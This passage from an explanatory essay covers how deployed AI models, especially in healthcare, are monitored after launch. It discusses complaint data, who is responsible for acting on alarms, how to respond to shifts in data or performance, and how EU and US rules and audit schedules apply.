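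The users were right about the direction of the bias, but the most widely shared examples made it look much stronger than it was. People are more likely to share a test that reveals a problem than one that doesn't. Such tests need few resources, but they work only if users can choose the inputs and see the results, which a patient can't easily do with an eye-screening model.

Reporting channels take less work for users, who only describe what went wrong and leave the operator to look for patterns. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of the people served. For example, a group that makes up 20% of patients but files 35% of reports is over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

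A group that files reports at 1.75 times the average rate may suffer more harm, or its members may report harm more readily. The reports alone can't show which, so any conclusion depends on an assumption about how readily the group reports. If it files at most 25% more reports per harmful event than average, its rate of harm must be at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. If it could file twice as many per event, the lower limit falls to 0.875, and the reports no longer show that the group suffers more harm than average.

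Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. They replayed the reports in the order they arrived and tested 29 groups defined by age and sex, allowing a 10% chance of any false alarm. The first alarm was for men aged 18 to 29 and came after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the test and the degree of over-representation it required. The alarms would have come between 22 February and 20 April 2021, before studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk.

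This is an impressive result from so few reports, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. The database also includes reports that manufacturers and health professionals must file, so a voluntary channel for complaints about a chatbot would probably collect less reliable information.

### More harm or more awareness

When complaints rise, either more people have suffered harm or more of those who suffer it are complaining. Leaving aside mistaken reports:

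complaints = people served × share harmed × share of those harmed who complain

Suppose a clinic screens 5,000 people a quarter and sends 5% of them, or 250 people, on a needless trip. If 8% of those people complain, the clinic gets 20 complaints. If it gets 40 the next quarter, the share sent on a needless trip may have doubled to 10%, or the share of those people who complain may have doubled to 16%.

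The best way to tell whether harm has doubled or only awareness has changed is to contact a random sample of everyone screened, including people who never complained. In a sample of 400, about 20 people would describe a needless trip if only awareness had changed, and about 40 if the harm had doubled. The clinic should check their accounts against medical records where it can, because patients may not know whether a trip was needless.

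Easier checks can help in the meantime. If a radio programme has encouraged people to complain, many new complaints will describe trips from before the broadcast. Complaints about unrelated matters, such as waiting times, may rise too. But a programme specifically about needless referrals could increase only complaints about referrals, so a steady number of complaints about waiting times wouldn't rule out greater awareness.

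### Why silence is weak evidence of safety

An absence of complaints does not show that a model is harmless. If a model harms 500 people in a community and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, there is an 8% chance that nobody will. People may not know that a model was involved, may not speak the language of the complaint form, or may fear the organisation that reads it. Those who have left the service may see no reason to complain.

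A group can also suffer more harm than others while sending fewer reports. Suppose a community makes up 20% of patients but only 5% of reports. If its members are a tenth as likely as the average patient to report a harm, they are harmed at 2.5 times the average rate. The test proposed by Dai and colleagues detects over-representation in reports, so it would never flag this community. When two groups are over-represented by the same factor, the test usually flags the larger one first.

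When a community sends unusually few complaints, the operator should therefore go and ask how the service is working, preferably through people the community trusts. The service may be working well there, but the operator can't tell that from a lack of complaints.

### The dispute over participation

Supporters of participation argue that the people affected should help decide what counts as harm. Okolo (2020) writes in *AI in the "Real World"* that communities should be primary stakeholders in AI systems, not just beneficiaries. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that reports from the public reveal new problems and that combining the reports helps people decide what to do.

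Experience in the Thai clinics supports this view. The developers saw rejecting a poor photograph as a cautious choice that protected accuracy, while the nurses saw that it meant another journey for a patient who might be healthy. An accuracy figure can't show which of these effects matters more, and the developers would have had trouble considering the extra journey if nobody had told them about it.

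Okolo goes further and argues that the researchers could have prevented the failures by learning enough from nurses and patients before launch. That is plausible for poor lighting and slow internet, which a visitor can check in advance, but less so for failures that depend on what thousands of people will say to a chatbot. The researchers in Thailand also did do some fieldwork before launch.

Critics reply that the people who come forward may not represent everyone else. This is a serious problem if an operator uses reports to estimate how common a harm is, but a much smaller one if it uses them to discover the harm. A single nurse can correctly report that patients lose a day's work when their images are rejected, and a random sample can then show how many patients this happens to.

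Participation can also become unpaid work. For ReadAI, 2,900 volunteers spent 475 hours labeling recordings, only about ten minutes each. But teachers had to review about 800 AI-written lesson plans for each of six grades in every state that used them, and again whenever the curriculum changed. ASHABot, a chatbot for Indian health workers, sent questions it couldn't answer to local experts who already had other duties. The experts often replied too late, and some patients left without guidance. An operator that depends on such work should pay for it and give people time to do it.

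Reporting a fault doesn't always get it fixed, and users sometimes have to adapt instead. VetBot's staff told its developers that the chatbot didn't recognise some local words used by farmers in Tamil Nadu, including different words for "fever". The developers added some of the words to the chatbot's instructions, but the list kept growing, and eventually they asked the farmers to use standard Tamil.

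## Who must monitor, when, and what follows an alarm

An alarm helps nobody until someone acts on it, and the model keeps making mistakes in the meantime. The harm that builds up before a correction is:

extra errors = extra errors per day × (days to obtain labels + days to detect the change + days to respond)

Suppose a model makes 200 decisions a day about people in one group, and its error rate for them rises by ten percentage points, adding 20 errors a day. If it takes 60 days to get labels and detect the rise, and another 14 to review it, the model makes 20 × 74 = 1,480 extra errors before anyone corrects it.

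Different practices shorten different parts of the delay. In this invented breakdown, the hospital waits 30 days for outcomes and needs another 30 to collect enough of them:

| Change in practice | Labels | Detection | Response | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 30 days | 14 days | 1,480 |
| Experts label a random sample within five days | 5 days | 30 days | 14 days | 980 |
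| Staff label more cases from the group | 30 days | 10 days | 14 days | 1,080 |
| A named person can act on an agreed plan | 30 days | 30 days | 2 days | 1,240 |
| All three | 5 days | 10 days | 2 days | 340 |

Complaints from users can also speed up detection. Monitoring inputs can let staff start looking for the cause before the labels arrive. Local validation does not shorten these delays, but it can prevent errors that a model would otherwise make from its first day at a new site.

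The formula counts all errors equally and assumes they start suddenly. If the error rate rose steadily over the first 60 days, the total would be 880, although a gradual rise would probably take longer to detect.

Correcting the model doesn't help the people already affected by its errors. In the example, the model made 14,800 decisions about the group in those 74 days. If the hospital kept the inputs, score and model version for each case, it can run the corrected model on the same inputs and contact the people whose results change. Without those records, the hospital may have to examine everyone again or leave the errors in place.

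### The responsibility vacuum in hospitals

Some faults last much longer than 74 days. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists, legal experts and specialists in medical data, nearly all in the United States. One had worked at an institution where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense. At 20 extra errors a day, six months would mean about 3,600. Any model that used those results would have received bad inputs, although the fault itself was not in a model.

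Nearly all the interviewees knew that models can get worse over time. Yet the researchers found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic hospitals. The chief medical informatics officer at one major centre said that about five years earlier, nobody there had monitored anything. The centre's first rule was to check each model at least once a year.

Owens and colleagues call this a responsibility vacuum, because many professions help put a model into use but none takes charge of maintaining it. One machine-learning researcher thought that checking a deployed model wasn't a researcher's job, and that hospital IT departments were too busy with old software to do it. Hospitals often rely on doctors to catch mistakes, which a legal expert compared to leaving only the goalkeeper on a soccer field. Doctors may have neither the time nor the training to assess a model.

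A failure that affects a small group is especially easy to miss. One interviewee imagined a tool that works badly for middle-aged Muslim women. A nurse might notice one bad result and another nurse a second one months later, but each would look like an isolated case unless somebody collected them.

The researchers also argue that ignorance can be strategic, since institutions don't always face liability for harms they say they didn't know about. That may be true of some hospitals, but the interviewees also described staff shortages, high turnover and a fear of "being left behind", which could cause the same neglect without anyone wanting to avoid the facts. With 21 participants, some recruited through personal contacts, the study can't establish which explanation is more common.

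One interviewee proposed regulating hospital AI the way the US regulates hospital laboratories. A laboratory has to validate a test locally even if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Inspectors visit, and the laboratory must appoint a director, who can delegate the work but remains the single point of contact. A similar director for AI would make clear who should receive an alarm. Small hospitals might struggle to find someone qualified, though several could share a director.

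### What developers and deployers can each see

Even a good director would see only part of the system. In AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues list who should monitor, and who should fix what monitoring finds, as open questions. Their workshops had more than 250 participants, one of whom asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Developers and deployers (the organisations that use a model) typically have different pieces of the evidence:

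| Evidence | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and changes to the model | Yes | Often not |
| Local users, working practices and outcomes | Only if deployers share them | Yes |
| The same fault at other sites | Only if deployers report it | Usually not |

Suppose each of 20 clinics normally finds five missed cases a month, and an update to the model raises this to seven. A single clinic would find seven or more about one month in four by chance, so it has little reason to suspect the update. Across all the clinics, the total rises from 100 to 140, which would almost never happen by chance. The developer could discover the problem quickly if the clinics sent it their counts, but it would need their help to find out which patients the model was missing.

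Deployers also need information from developers. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. That exercise was harder than most monitoring, but a hospital has a similar problem when it tries to explain a model's fault without knowing whose data the model was trained on.

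Companies may be unable to share activity logs because the logs contain personal data that they can't legally share without consent, or because of promises to business customers. They also treat much of the relevant information as proprietary and have little incentive to report incidents. A contract could require a hospital to send monthly error counts instead of individual records, and a vendor to announce every update.

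Rao and colleagues don't recommend how often to monitor. Participants asked whether the schedule should depend on time, on events or on both, and whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous.

One way to choose is to use the harm formula. If the hospital will tolerate at most 400 extra errors from a ten-point rise in the error rate, it has 20 days to correct the model. If labels take five days and the response takes two, 13 days remain for detection. The hospital can then calculate how many cases it must label each day. Checking the dashboard more often won't help much if too few new labels have arrived.

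### Matching the response to the shift

After an alarm, the team should first check for a data fault or a change in how people record outcomes. What it should do next depends on the cause:

| Response | Where it fits | What it won't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the data | A software fault or new instrument has changed the recorded inputs | A real change in people or outcomes |
| Change the threshold | The scores still rank cases well, but too many or too few cross the line | Poor ranking |
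| Recalibrate | Label shift, or scores that are consistently too high or too low | Errors that vary in direction from case to case |
| Retrain | Covariate shift towards people who were scarce in the training data, or concept shift if new labels are available | Labels that record the wrong thing |
| Restrict use | The failure affects only one group, site or task | A failure whose extent nobody knows |
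| Withdraw | The harm is serious, no quick repair exists and the alternative is better | The underlying fault |

One of the hospital specialists told Owens and colleagues that predictions always drift, and that when the drift passes a limit, the team usually tries retraining and new thresholds. Retraining can be the wrong choice. If a new blood analyser reads 10% higher, retraining on a mixture of old and new readings may produce a model that suits neither machine. Converting the new readings to the old scale would be quicker and more accurate.

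Retraining also does not help if the labels are the problem. More recent spending records would not have fixed the model that used medical costs to represent medical need. A moderation company whose reviewers misunderstand a community's slang has to find different reviewers before it retrains.

Dolin and colleagues propose that a hospital using a medical model first test for a change in the data, then test whether performance has fallen, then identify the patients affected, and finally collect new labels from them to recalibrate the model. This directs scarce labels to where they are most useful. But a hospital that checks performance only after its input monitor raises an alarm will miss a pure concept shift, so it should also check a labeled sample regularly, even when the inputs look normal.

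Withdrawing a model can also do harm. Suppose the model's error rate for the group has risen from 10% to 20%, and the group accounts for 200 cases a day. Withdrawing the model prevents ten errors a day if staff working without it would make errors in 15% of cases, but causes ten more if they would make errors in 25%. The hospital therefore needs to know how well its staff perform without the model and whether they have time to take over the work.

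Restricting a model's use can create a different inequality. If a clinic stops using an eye-screening model for one group, that group avoids the model's mistakes but may wait weeks for a specialist while everyone else gets an answer immediately. This may still be safer for a short time. After any repair, the team should check every group again, because an update can widen a gap between groups, as it did for the veterans' pneumonia model.

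### Why to decide before launch

According to Rao and colleagues, workshop participants wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction. They also said that it is often unclear what to do once a monitor finds an anomaly. A hospital could write a rule such as this for its sepsis model, which had a sensitivity of 60% at launch:

- If there is good evidence that sensitivity at any clinic is below 55%, a named doctor has two working days to investigate.
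- If the doctor hasn't found and fixed the cause by then, or sensitivity is clearly below 45%, the clinic stops using the scores and returns to its previous routine.
- The clinic starts using the model again only after tests on newly labeled local cases show a sensitivity of at least 55%.

The percentages here are invented. Dolin and colleagues say the limit should reflect a clinically meaningful fall in performance, so doctors need to help choose it. The right numbers also depend on how good the previous routine was.

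Agreeing on the rule before an alarm saves time and makes the decision harder to manipulate. If the rule is still undecided when an alarm occurs, a manager who championed the model may find reasons to accept a seven-point fall, or choose a comparison period that makes the fall look smaller. The tolerance also determines how many labels the hospital needs, so the hospital can't plan its monitoring properly until it has chosen a tolerance.

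For the same reason, the model needs a named owner who has the authority to switch it off, a deputy for holidays and access to someone who understands the data. Otherwise the hospital may take two weeks to respond to an alarm, even with an owner named on a form.

A rule written before launch may turn out to be wrong, because treatments change and the first months of use may show that a limit produces too many false alarms. The hospital should be able to revise the rule, but should record the reason and avoid relaxing it while an alarm is open. If a failure looks dangerous, the hospital can always act sooner than the rule requires.

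### European rules on data and monitoring

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes duties directly relevant to changes of place and population. Article 10 covers the data behind "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and medicine. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional characteristics of the setting where people will use the system.

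*Article 10 data and data governance* uses more qualified wording. The data must take account of the setting "to the extent required by the intended purpose". They must also have suitable statistical properties, including "where applicable" for the groups on whom the provider (usually the developer) intends the system to be used. The article doesn't list those groups or require a separate test at every hospital or office.

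*Article 72* (SpringLex, 2024) requires providers to collect and analyse performance data actively and systematically throughout a system's lifetime. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and providers must use them to check that the system still complies with the Act. Deployers have a smaller duty under Article 26. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and report certain risks.

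Most of these duties have no practical effect yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed its high-risk requirements, including Article 10. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment didn't postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that define them. The most natural reading is that providers don't have to follow Article 72 until those rules apply.

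One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest. The European Commission can no longer impose a common template for monitoring plans. It must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

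A high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date must meet the new requirements only if its design later changes significantly. New copies of the same model are also exempt. A change in the population doesn't count as a design change, so an old model could become much less accurate for one community and still be exempt. The exemption may also discourage providers from making major repairs, since these could bring a system under the full rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

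The amendment makes it easier to measure gaps between groups. Article 4a lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and other data would not be enough. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

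These safeguards address some of the privacy objections to measuring groups, but they make long-term monitoring harder. A hospital can't send patients' ethnicity to the developer, and it may have to collect the information again to check whether a corrected gap has reopened. Article 4a also doesn't oblige deployers to look for bias.

### American rules on audits and planned changes

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use software that helps choose whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, as Liu notes. The city's rules require auditors to compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. They don't require comparisons by age or disability, and an auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

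An employer that has never used a tool can rely on an audit of other employers' data, so it can start using the tool without testing it on its own applicants, who may be quite different from those in the audit. The law also does not require the employer to stop using the tool, however large the gap in the audit results.

Colorado's 2024 act required deployers to assess a system's impact at deployment, every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. In May 2026 the state replaced that act with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Liu, the new law drops the impact assessments and focuses on giving people notice, an explanation of adverse outcomes, and human review.

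These rights may help someone overturn a bad decision, but they are a poor substitute for monitoring. A reviewer who sees one rejected applicant at a time can't tell whether the model rejects too many people from the applicant's community. The company could find out by comparing reversal rates across groups, though the figures would omit people who never ask for a review.

The FDA regulates medical software that counts as a device. Dolin and colleagues report that its guidance emphasises continuing evaluation, including statistically valid monitoring in real use, but that few registered AI tools have a surveillance plan. Owens and colleagues point out that many models hospitals use fall outside the agency's oversight.

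Since December 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan", in which a manufacturer describes how it may later change a device, for example by retraining its model on new data. After approval, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess the benefits and risks.

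Such a plan could shorten the response to an alarm, because the manufacturer wouldn't have to wait for permission to retrain the model. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone will raise the alarm. Manufacturers must separately report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a higher error rate in one group may never produce a clear incident. As one legal expert told Owens and colleagues, it is hard to show that a tool harmed a patient who was already ill.

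| Law | Groups | Places | What prompts a new check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those the provider intends to serve, with no fixed list | The intended setting, with no required test at each site | A substantial modification, with no set fall in performance |
| New York City | Sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations | Data can come from other employers in some cases | A year since the last audit |
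| Colorado, from 2027 | No regular comparison | No local test | An adverse decision about one person |
| FDA change plans | No fixed list in the statute | No fixed list in the statute | A change that the plan covers |

### Audits by the calendar or by the market

Liu argues that fairness audits should be timed by changes in the market, not by the calendar. In Cook County's southern suburbs, the measure of unfairness in property tax fell by nearly a fifth between revaluations, although the county's valuations stayed the same. Auditors who checked only when the model changed would have missed this.

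Annual audits can also be slow to detect a change. If a change is equally likely to begin on any day of the year, the average wait for the next audit is six months. At 20 extra errors a day, a model would make about 3,900 extra errors by the end of a 14-day review. An auditor who averages the whole year's data may still overlook the change. If the error rate rose by ten points two months before the audit, the annual average would rise by only 1.7 points.

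A market trigger might require the county to audit its valuations whenever price growth in the cheapest and most expensive fifths of neighbourhoods differed by more than ten percentage points. At the average pace of price growth in the southern suburbs between 2017 and 2022, this rule would have led to an audit after about a year, two years before the next revaluation.

That audit would have found the tax becoming fairer, so the trigger would have correctly detected a change in the market, but not harm. The trigger might also have missed the overvaluation of 2023, which appeared when price growth slowed, not when prices diverged. Liu's evidence shows that the timing of an audit can change its findings, but the study didn't compare audit schedules or test a trigger.

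Fixed dates are also easier to enforce, because an inspector can ask for an audit report from the past year. To enforce a trigger, the inspector has to know that the population or market has changed, and the company often holds the data that would show this. The company could also choose a measure that rarely changes, or dispute whether the measure has crossed the limit. Fixed dates also let companies budget for audits and book auditors in advance.

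A public measure would answer part of this objection. Anyone can check recorded house prices, and a lender's regulator could use local unemployment figures. Public measures are much harder to find for a hospital's patients or the meaning of slang. In those cases, the trigger would probably have to be a measured rise in errors, which requires regular labeling anyway.

More frequent deadlines could achieve much of the same benefit. Liu cites a 2022 settlement between the US government and Meta over housing advertisements, which required the company to report to an independent reviewer every four months against numerical targets. The average wait for the next report would then be two months, which in the running example would mean about 1,500 extra errors instead of 3,900, if each report covered recent data for the affected group.

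The strongest arrangement would probably combine scheduled and triggered audits. A law could set a maximum interval between audits and require an earlier one if a named measure passed a fixed limit. The deadline would still apply if the trigger failed, and a company couldn't postpone an audit by arguing that nothing had changed.
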